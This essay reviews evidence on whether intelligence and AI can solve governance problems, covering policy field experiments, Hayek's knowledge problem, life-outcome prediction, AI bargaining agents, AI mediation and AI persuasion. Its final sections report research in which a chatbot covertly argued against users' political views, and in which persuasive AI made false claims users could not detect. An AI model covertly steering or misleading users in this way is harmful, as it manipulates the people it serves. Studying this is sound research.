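To test directly whether governments fail because they lack knowledge, economists can give information to some of them at random and see what they do. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Research Affects Policy*, with the help of Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. Brazilian mayors are well suited to this test because voters elect them directly and they have real control over local taxes and schools.

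One of their experiments, on beliefs, involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and could then bid for the result of a real study. They bid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and on average gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars. After seeing a result, they moved roughly a third of the way from their own guess towards it on average, although about a quarter did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than statistical theory would recommend under the researchers' assumptions. On average they did not favour results that fitted what they already believed.

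The experiment on policy was larger. Of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 at random to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Earlier trials had found such letters effective. In Peru, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10 percent, and one that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20 percent. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. They reached at least one official in 81 percent of the municipalities.

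In the comparison group, 31.7 percent of officials said their municipality sent reminders. For mayors who came, attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is about four points.

Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information holds back some policies. That is a fair conclusion for this policy, though they are careful about its limits. The mayors may have responded to hearing that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. A trusted organisation hosted the session. Above all, the letters were cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive, and mayors already wanted more revenue. The researchers had picked a policy from which almost no organised groups stood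 to lose. It required no long-term promise and there was little disagreement about its purpose, so ignorance was unusually likely to be the main obstacle. Even so, if the mayors who attended were otherwise like the comparison group, nearly six in ten of their municipalities were still not sending reminders up to two years later.

Hjort and colleagues also ask why the mayors did not already have this information, since they valued it and the studies were public. They suggest that mayors may find it hard to discover and interpret good research, or that too many people may be pressing selective evidence on them. The mayors needed somebody to read the studies and explain them in plain Portuguese, which is fairly easy intellectual work that nobody had done for them.

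### What American cities did with their own results

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) looks at governments that had run the research themselves, whereas the Brazilian mayors learned about research from elsewhere. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities carried out 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses psychology to improve official letters and emails. In one trial, some people with an unpaid traffic fine got the city's existing letter and others got a simpler one. In most of the other trials, the city had sent no such message before. Across the 73 trials, the team's versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 percent.

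These cities had few excuses for ignoring the results. They had helped design the letters, their lawyers and political leaders had approved the letters before the trial began, and the evidence came from their own residents. Over a year starting in March 2021, the researchers contacted all the departments involved to ask whether they had kept using the new version. They had in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent.

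The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a new version. They adopted 25 percent of the versions that had done no better than the old practice, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30 percent of those with a statistically significant one. Whether the city had already been sending a letter before the trial mattered far more. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but kept only 6 of the 52 letters created for the trial. Two of the letters they dropped had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

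DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. An annual letter already has a member of staff responsible for it and a scheduled date, so someone will send it next year whatever it says. A letter created only for a trial has neither, so it stops after the trial. The cost of postage does not explain the gap, because it was just as large for emails. A city's general competence does not explain it either, because the gap also appears between trials in the same city.

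Forgetfulness seems to have played only a small part. Several of the officials said they remembered the results, and 14 out of 15 got them right, in some cases years later. The researchers later asked staff from 25 trials in which a successful letter had gone unused, along with 45 officials from other cities, what would help most. The respondents ranked priority from senior decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

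Evidence did seem to matter, though, when cities were already sending a letter. They adopted 90 percent of the new versions that had a statistically significant benefit and 45 percent of those that did not. The number of cases is small, but the difference suggests that knowledge is very useful once there is a routine for acting on it. The researchers estimate that the trials improved the outcomes cities cared about by an average of 0.89 percentage points, and that adopting every successful version would have improved them by 2.7 points.

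DellaVigna and colleagues did not assign the old and new letters at random, so the two groups of trials may differ in ways they could not measure. They found some support in the Brazilian data, where they estimate that the session was about ten times as likely to persuade municipalities that already sent letters as those that did not. That estimate is imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well. They also cite a study of projects funded by the American aid agency, in which innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely as others to spread widely, though those innovations may also have been cheaper.

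Inertia does not fit neatly under ignorance, interests, broken promises or disagreement. The cities knew the result, nobody was fighting it, and everyone wanted people to pay their fines. The cities stopped sending the letter because it was no one's job. People who leave inertia out of their list of causes will tend to blame opponents or some unknown cause, when sometimes nobody was assigned the work.

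### Lentils and vaccines in Udaipur

Solving a social problem takes action by others as well as by governments. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2010), in *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India*, studied parents in Udaipur, a poor district of Rajasthan. They randomly assigned 134 villages to three groups. In 30 villages, a vaccination camp came reliably every month. Another 30 had the same camp, and parents also received a kilogram of raw lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates when the child completed the course. The remaining 74 had only the usual health services. The researchers then checked the records of 1,640 children aged one to three.

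In villages with the usual services, 6 percent of children were fully immunised. The figure was 18 percent in villages with reliable camps and 39 percent where the camps also offered lentils and plates. These incentives lowered the cost per fully vaccinated child from 55.83 dollars to 27.94 dollars, according to J-PAL's *Improving Immunization Rates Through Regular Camps and Incentives in India*, a summary by the research network that Banerjee and Duflo helped to found. A nurse costs about the same whether ten children come or thirty, so the cost per child falls when more children come.

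These results suggest that many parents were willing to vaccinate their children but kept putting off a tiring trip whose benefit was distant and invisible, and that a small reward on the day was enough to get them to go. Missing medical knowledge is hard to blame, since the vaccines were the same in every village. Firm opposition also seems an unlikely explanation, because parents who believed that vaccines would harm their children would be unlikely to change their minds for a bag of lentils.

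The trial also supports the people who think intelligence matters. People had to think of offering lentils and then test the idea, because a sensible official might well have expected the gifts to raise the cost per child. The obstacle was one of incentives, and a clever design got more than twice as many children past it at half the cost per child. It is a small example of the kind of implementation plan that Fukuyama says is missing.

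The plan still left 61 percent of the children without a full course, and it may not work elsewhere. *Realist Synthesis of the International Theory and Evidence*, a review of vaccination programmes in poorer countries, describes a trial in Zimbabwe where cash payments, with or without conditions, did not significantly increase the number of fully vaccinated children. The reviewers suggest that mobile teams were often already bringing vaccines to families, so the money did not improve access, and that some families received the conditional payment without meeting the conditions. A planner who copied the Udaipur reward without asking why parents were staying away could easily have wasted the money.

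### How to tell the causes apart

All three studies share a bias, because researchers can run a trial only where somebody in charge lets them. Mayors will attend a talk on reminder letters, but a water mafia will not agree to a trial of ways to shut it down. Field experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about ignorance, routine and small incentives, but very little about how often powerful people block reforms, which has to be judged from other signs.

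| Main cause | What one would expect to see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No place has solved the problem, however well governed, or officials change course when they learn the answer | Research, or getting the answer to whoever decides |
| Conflict of interest | A group that would lose is spending money or political favours to stop the change | Compensation, or a way for the winners to act together |
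| Commitment problem | Both sides like the terms, but one wants a guarantee | Payment in advance, or an enforcer whom both sides trust |
| Disagreement about ends | The parties accept the same forecast and still want different things | A vote or a compromise |
| Inertia | Nobody objects and nobody acts | Making it part of somebody's job |

Comparing places is often the easiest way to start. If a neighbouring city with similar incomes and the same engineers has had clean water for twenty years, ignorance of the design cannot be why the other city lacks it, although ignorance of how the neighbour got the plan past its union might be. If the neighbour had no water mafia, or bought it out, that suggests interests are blocking clean water in the other city.

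People's stated reasons are weaker evidence. Few groups admit to blocking clean water to protect their income. They are more likely to say that the science is uncertain or that the city has more urgent needs, so a conflict of interest can look like ignorance or an honest disagreement about goals. One test is to meet the stated objection and see whether the opposition continues. If opponents get the study they asked for and then ask for another, they probably didn't lack information.

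Several causes may operate at once, and removing one may only expose the next. A mayor who learns about a better water tariff may find that the union opposes it, and a deal that offers the workers a pension may then fail because nobody trusts the next council to honor it. An adviser could ask the union whether it would accept the pension if the whole sum were already in an account abroad that no council could touch. If the union says yes, it had objected because it didn't trust the promise, and the city should look for a lender and a trustee. If it still says no, the offer may be too small, or the workers may value something a pension cannot replace, such as having work to do and a say in how the city runs its water.

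## Information that reasoning alone cannot supply

The adviser who asks the union about an account abroad learns something she could not have worked out by reasoning alone, because the answer depends on what the workers privately fear. Similarly, a doctor can reason about which test to order and what to do about the result, but however brilliant she is, she has to test a sample to learn the patient's blood group. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this point against hopes for superintelligence in general, arguing that knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world.

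Facts like these are part of "everything else" in the formula that combined intelligence with everything else. A council that lacks them can use ten times as much reasoning and still not know the lowest offer the union would accept. How much this limits machine reasoning depends on how many of the facts a government needs are of this kind, and on how difficult or expensive they are to find out.

### Knowledge that nobody holds in one place

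The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that reasoning alone cannot supply most of the knowledge an economy runs on. He granted that if a single mind had every fact about a society's resources, techniques and wants, the problem of how best to use those resources would be "purely one of logic". But no mind has all these facts, because they are scattered among millions of people who each know a little and whose beliefs sometimes conflict.

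Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but he doubted that it could gather knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on tramp steamers. The shipper has to know that a certain ship is about to leave half full, and that information will be useless in a week. Other people know that a machine is idle, or that a colleague has an unused skill. They learn much of this on the job and could not easily write it down. Even if they reported it, the clerks compiling the statistics would have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and would lose the details that matter for the decision.

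Hayek argued that prices let people act on facts they do not have. If a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, though hardly any of them know which of the two things happened. The price is also information that did not exist until people bid against each other, so a planner who abolished the bidding would lose some of the facts that the plan required.

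The argument is strongest where circumstances change daily and someone on the spot can respond. It is weaker where the useful facts change slowly. For example, a ministry can count the villages that lack a well without relying on a market.

### Lange's computer

Hayek was joining a debate that had begun 25 years earlier. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every steelworks and locomotive, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and planners cannot tell whether a new railway is worth the resources it would use. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. In an essay published posthumously in 1967, he wrote that he would now simply give the equations to a computer and have the solution in less than a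 second.

That would answer somebody who thought the arithmetic was too slow. Hayek's objection was that nobody had the numbers to put into the equations.

The calculation is also hard. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). He treated the plan as a linear programme, a calculation that finds the most valuable mix of products that limited supplies allow. With the best methods he knew of, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide. The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem that size in one second. But someone in Moscow can't use a coat that is in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different quantities. With only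 a thousand places, n is a thousand times larger and the calculation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which is about a thousand years.

Better machines and methods could weaken this part of his case. If the number of steps grew only as n², computing the same plan would take about twelve days. Shalizi points out that people trading in pairs can approach a set of prices at about that rate, but the outcome depends on the order of the trades, and the result is a market, not a plan. But his estimate also leaves out fixed costs, such as the cost of flying a plane whether or not anyone is on board, and these generally make the calculation far harder.

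Faster computing would not stop factory managers from lying to planners about what they can produce, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for that. Somebody also has to tell the computer what to maximise. The plan needs a weight for every product, and these weights determine, for example, how many towels the country will give up for one more bedsheet. People disagree about the weights, and nobody, not even a dictator, has real opinions about millions of them. If citizens vote on a summary of the plan, officials have to fill in the rest, and their choices also express values.

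Companies can plan because profit lets them compare towels with bedsheets. But profit depends on what people can afford to pay, so Shalizi thinks leaving everything to the market is also a choice of values, one that puts a rich person's whim ahead of a poor person's dinner.

### Prices, files and language models all leave things out

Shalizi later applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay he wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that no person or office can take in a whole society, so institutions work with simplified pictures of it, which they call coarse-grainings. A price reduces everything about the supply of tin to one number, a census sorts people into a limited set of categories, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. On this view, AI is another way of simplifying society,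 with its own blind spots, and it will change markets and bureaucracies without making them unnecessary.

The details that a simplification leaves out can matter more to some people than to others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain market sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed enough good grain into poor grain to reach a more valuable grade. The farmers who had sold to them felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. A more intelligent official in Beijing might have suspected the figures, but someone would still have had to check the barns to find out how much grain there was.

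Farrell and Shalizi agree that AI eases part of Hayek's problem. Large organisations often fail to use what their own staff know. Papers in a Nebraska field office may matter when somebody reads them alongside statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. Language models can combine such material once it is machine-readable. They can also translate between the jargons of the army, navy and air force, which currently cause serious coordination failures.

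They worry more about unusual cases. Developers train a statistical model to do well on average, which makes it somewhat less accurate in rare situations. A benefits clerk who meets a case that the rules did not foresee may stop to think about what the rules are for, while an automated system may put the case in the nearest category with great confidence. AI can handle some new problems, and has already found new proofs in mathematics. But a mathematician can write down everything that a proof depends on, whereas an unusual fact about a benefits claimant may never have reached the file, and better reasoning cannot supply it.

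Autocrats have a similar problem. Police who suppress every open protest also suppress the behaviour that would show who is discontented, so a model trained on police records has little to learn from.

### Predicting what happens to a child

If analysts mainly lacked skill in reasoning from the facts they already have, then good analysts with unusually rich data should predict people's lives well. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, using a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. Competitors received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had collected the data at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine.

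In 2017, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had been laid off. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families and were judged on their predictions for the rest. The score was R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for predicting every outcome exactly. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only slightly beat a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert. The size of an error depended far more on the family than on the team's method, and all the teams had difficulty predicting unusually high or low grades.

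The sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists were missing some important variables. Both turned out to matter when Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They began by splitting the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

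E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything in the child's record and f(X) is the prediction. E stands for an average, so E[Y | X] is the average grade of all children with the same record, and Var(Y | X) is how much their grades vary. A cleverer analyst can bring the prediction closer to that average, but the variation in grades among children with the same record stays in the error until somebody changes what the record contains.

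The interviews showed where such variation comes from. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but after the survey at age nine her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella eventually dropped out of school. No earlier survey could have recorded the death. Lola did better than the best model predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. An interviewer could have asked about neighbours, but each extra question makes it rarer for two children to have the same record, so researchers need data on many more children to learn what the answers mean.

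### Whether newer methods do better

The Challenge's methods date from 2017. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, only 0.01 better than a model with a single variable. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income, at 0.53, and the child's height, at 0.62. Because the researchers used standard methods similar to those of the Challenge, their results show that the Challenge's six outcomes were not unusually difficult to predict, but not how well the newest kinds of model would do.

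A Dutch competition held in 2024 included newer models and far more data. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*). Some teams had government registers covering about 6 million people. Others had surveys, with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

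| | Best model using registers | Best model using surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actual parents it identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| Overall score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors. Two approaches related to today's chatbots, a fine-tuned language model and a similar network trained on life histories, each scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Increasing the register sample beyond about 100,000 people brought little improvement.

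The surveys had a great advantage over the registers because interviewers had asked people whether they intended to have a child, which the registers did not record. A simple model using only that answer scored 0.64, and most of the survey models did not beat it. The answer was more useful for prediction than millions of extra records.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated how much chance in conception and pregnancy would limit a forecast made with perfect knowledge of everyone's intentions. They estimated a maximum score between 0.86 and 0.94 for the surveys, so better data and methods could still improve on 0.76. The true maximum could be higher, because advances in biology may make some of this chance predictable, or lower, because the simulation left out chance in work and love.

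*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a more recent attempt, a language model with 24 billion parameters further trained on life histories. From sequences of events alone, the model recovers known patterns such as the higher pay of educated people and the lower pay of mothers. These are facts about groups, and a model can get them right while being wrong about most individuals.

Governments often need only facts about groups. The trial in Udaipur found that offering lentils raised vaccination rates, although nobody could have predicted which children would complete the course. The weakness of individual forecasts is therefore a strong objection to a plan to identify, at age nine, the children who will fail at school, but a much weaker objection to using AI to choose between policies. However, the average effect of an untried policy may be just as hard to predict, as the cash payments in Zimbabwe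 suggest. Shalizi argues that societies have to experiment because they can almost never know beforehand which institution will suit a problem best.

### What machines could find out

AI can help gather information as well as reason about it. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) describes two groups of policy experts who seldom work together. One group brings people into a room and learns who could do what by when, but sees little of the wider system. The other builds computer models of the system that include little about what is happening in particular places. A language model could record the discussions, pick out the arguments and assumptions, pass them to the modellers and bring the results back to the room. The commentary presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

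Asking people questions also takes much less work than it used to. In 1945, a ministry that wanted to hear from every shipper would have had to send officials to the docks. A machine can hold millions of conversations at once and, unlike a printed questionnaire, follow up on an odd answer. Since a single question about intentions added so much in the Netherlands, these conversations might greatly loosen the limit Hayek saw on what a central authority can learn.

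How easily missing information can be obtained depends on why it is missing. If it is on paper in a filing cabinet, somebody can scan it. If it is in a foreman's habits, an observer who watches him work and asks him to explain will probably get part of it. An experiment can show how people respond to a new policy, though it may take years if the outcome is how their children turn out.

Information is harder to get when somebody benefits from hiding it. The union may know the smallest pension it would accept, but it has the same reason to hide that from the council's machine as from the council. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if Chinese leaders began judging junior officials by reports from a language model, the officials who now manipulate the statistics would learn to manipulate what the model reads. Intelligence still helps somewhat, because a clever questioner can compare answers or offer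 terms that reward honesty.

Some information does not exist yet, and this can be true of people's preferences as well as of future events. Shalizi notes that people can only guess at what they want from an economy and may be unhappy when they get it, so any plan needs feedback from the people who live under it. A resident who has always bought water by the can may name a price she would pay for a tap, but she will have a much better idea after using one for a year. Union members may have no settled view on trading their jobs for pensions until they have met, heard what their colleagues fear and voted. AI might help them discuss the trade, but it cannot find out their decision before they make it.

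A machine might predict a council's decision, perhaps very accurately. But if the council published the forecast before the meeting, the members could take it into account and vote differently. If the council instead acted on the forecast and cancelled the meeting, the members might never form the view the council believed it was following.

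## Whether intelligence can loosen political constraints

Diplomats, party whips and campaign managers use intelligence to work out which offer a hostile group would accept, which argument might persuade a doubtful voter, or how to word a treaty so that cheating can be detected. If machines could do this work far better, more intelligence might end political deadlocks as well as find cures. Fukuyama's claim that intelligence cannot overcome the opposition to a city's water system would then be false, or true only of the amount of intelligence cities have had so far.

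### Negotiating for a million people

One of Ronald Coase's examples was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose the machinery is worth 100 dollars a week to the confectioner and quiet is worth 60 to the doctor. If the doctor has a legal right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him 80 to put up with the noise, and both are better off. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor would have to offer at least 100 to stop it, which is more than quiet is worth to him. The machinery runs either way, and the law only determines whether the confectioner has to pay the doctor. This result, known as the Coase theorem, assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which is nearly true for two neighbours but far from true when a whole city has to bargain.

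Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could bring those costs close to zero. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences in detail and bargains for them all day. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would charge diesel trucks a fee to enter the street, and a truck's agent would pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour had to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop their price at once. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and set a joint price. In a research plan published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) describes similar agents that negotiate and check agreements on people's behalf.

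AI agents that bargain for residents would help with the problem Olson described, in which a million residents fail to contribute 5 dollars each to buy out 500 water sellers. Finding the residents and collecting their money would cost almost nothing. But an agent that faithfully serves one resident will keep her 5 dollars, because she gets the water whether or not she contributes. The agents could sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have joined. One resident could block it by refusing to sign if all million signatures were required. Lowering the requirement to 900,000 would prevent that, but each agent would then have a reason to hold out so that its owner could be among the 100,000 who don't pay.

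In Krier's example of the stubborn resident, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every nearby homeowner's consent. The owners form a bargaining club, and each privately states the lowest sum they would accept. Everyone then receives the same price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating.

Paying every owner the same price can block a project that could benefit everyone. Suppose 99 owners would accept 10,000 dollars each and one sincerely wants 50,000. Payments totaling 1.04 million dollars would satisfy them all, but at a single price the developer would have to pay 5 million. If the building is worth 3 million to the developer, it won't get built. Paying each owner the amount they ask for would avoid this, but it would give every owner a reason to overstate.

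Better software cannot remove this difficulty altogether. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation could be higher, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale without forcing people to take part or bringing in outside money. The proof assumes that both sides reason perfectly, so a machine could escape the result only by finding out the other side's true valuation.

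Krier's own remedies involve some coercion. Owners who claim a very high value would pay a regular tax on it, and a group that vetoed a project would compensate the people who lost out. These rules could well discourage bluffing, but somebody would need the authority to impose them, and homeowners who profit from their veto would have good reason to oppose them.

### Who owns what, and who makes people pay

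In the confectioner's case, who started with the legal right did not affect the noise but greatly affected the two men's incomes. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who starts with the right, because somebody has to decide whether people have a right to quiet or a right to make noise before any agent can negotiate. He also accepts that this choice can affect the outcome. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, though he would have refused had he been richer. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, with AI agents helping citizens to deliberate.

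That brings back much of the original political conflict. Water workers who say they have a right to their jobs and taxpayers who say no one has a right to a job disagree about the starting point of the bargain. The water mafia makes the problem worse. A city could probably buy it out, but paying armed men to stop threatening people treats their threats as a kind of property and encourages others to make threats so they can be paid too.

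Krier also keeps the state as the enforcer of agreements. If a trucking company refuses to pay the fee its agent agreed to, a court has to make it pay. He concedes that no higher authority can enforce the state's own promises, which is the commitment problem that kept the union from trusting the council's pension. He hopes that public records and automated audits will make breaking a promise more damaging to a government. This should help against secret bribery, where the problem is detection. It would help the union less, since a council that cancels a pension does so openly.

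One reader, commenting on the site of the essay's publisher, the Cosmos Institute, expected the system to favour the rich, because people with better agents could cheat its payment system and bribe the enforcers. Another reader pointed out that some friction is useful. A carefully written job application used to show that the applicant cared about the job, but AI now lets people produce one with almost no effort. To address inequality, Krier proposes a publicly funded basic agent for everyone, modelled on the public defender. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, predicts that bargaining costs will fall dramatically, but that the results will depend on whether the agents work inside one company's platform or across several.

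### A machine that drafts common ground

Prices do little to settle disagreements about whether 16-year-olds should vote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI mediator built for such disputes, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

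The researchers worked with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each member privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons for it. One language model then drafted many statements that the group might endorse. Another predicted, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. The members, who never spoke to each other, ranked the drafts that did best, criticised the winner in private, and then voted on revised versions.

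To compare the machine with people, the researchers appointed one member of each of 75 groups as mediator, with some training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would do against a professional.

Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side of a question minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. The machine may be only partly responsible for the convergence, because an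 exploratory analysis found a similar effect in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

A mediator can produce agreement by ignoring the minority, so Tessler and colleagues checked for this. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. The mediator's first statements weighted minority views in proportion, and its revised statements gave them a weight of 36 percent. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

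The researchers then ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. There was some evidence that opinions shifted on three other questions, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

The experiment is good evidence that part of what looks like disagreement about values goes away when somebody summarises everyone's view fairly. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. A water workers' union could endorse a paragraph in favour of clean water and fair treatment for staff and still go on strike a week later.

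Later discussion has mostly concerned larger groups and real decisions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* gives the example of American rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates debated for 20 years before reaching a formula that doctors and patient groups praised. The essay suggests that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. AI would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage, which matters because a summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to check. The essay warns that large groups may end up endorsing short, bland statements, and that a policy people support in principle may still fail if they do not trust each other to carry it out. People who never meet have little chance to build that trust. In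 a related criticism, *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

### Changing people's minds

A persuader tries to change people's views, whereas a mediator looks for a statement they can accept with the views they have. AI now persuades better than skilled humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table gives the effect of each kind of human persuader, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

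| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. About eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, improved their results too little to distinguish from chance.

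The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

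In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. But among participants Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

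Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes, unlike the people above, who had all agreed to a conversation. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

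Velez and colleagues treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a ballot. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a three-question scale, the covert effect was small but probably real, about a tenth the size of the open one. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings for it. Those who did usually got a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else, and users who had more than twice as many such conversations were no more persuaded. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

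The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting advantage of the open conversation, since the researchers measured its effect immediately and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects mostly fade. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, whereas the researchers only changed this one's instructions. But persuasive skill does little good until people are willing to listen, and a reformer with a superb chatbot would have to get the city's residents to spend 15 minutes discussing water tariffs.

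Even successful persuasion may leave the conflict in place. Suppose some residents oppose a new water system because they wrongly believe it will cost them more than buying from water sellers. Showing them the figures removes their reason to oppose it, and their first bill will confirm the figures. But the workers who expect to lose their jobs are right. If a chatbot persuaded them otherwise, the council would get its way, but the conflict would resume when the dismissal letters arrived. The union could also use the same chatbot to frighten residents about the new system, with true or false claims.

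An earlier experiment supports the distinction between moving closer on an issue and tolerating those who still disagree. Argyle (2025) and co-authors found that persuasive AI messages made some people's political attitudes more moderate but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their willingness to treat political opponents fairly.

### Citizens who can keep watch

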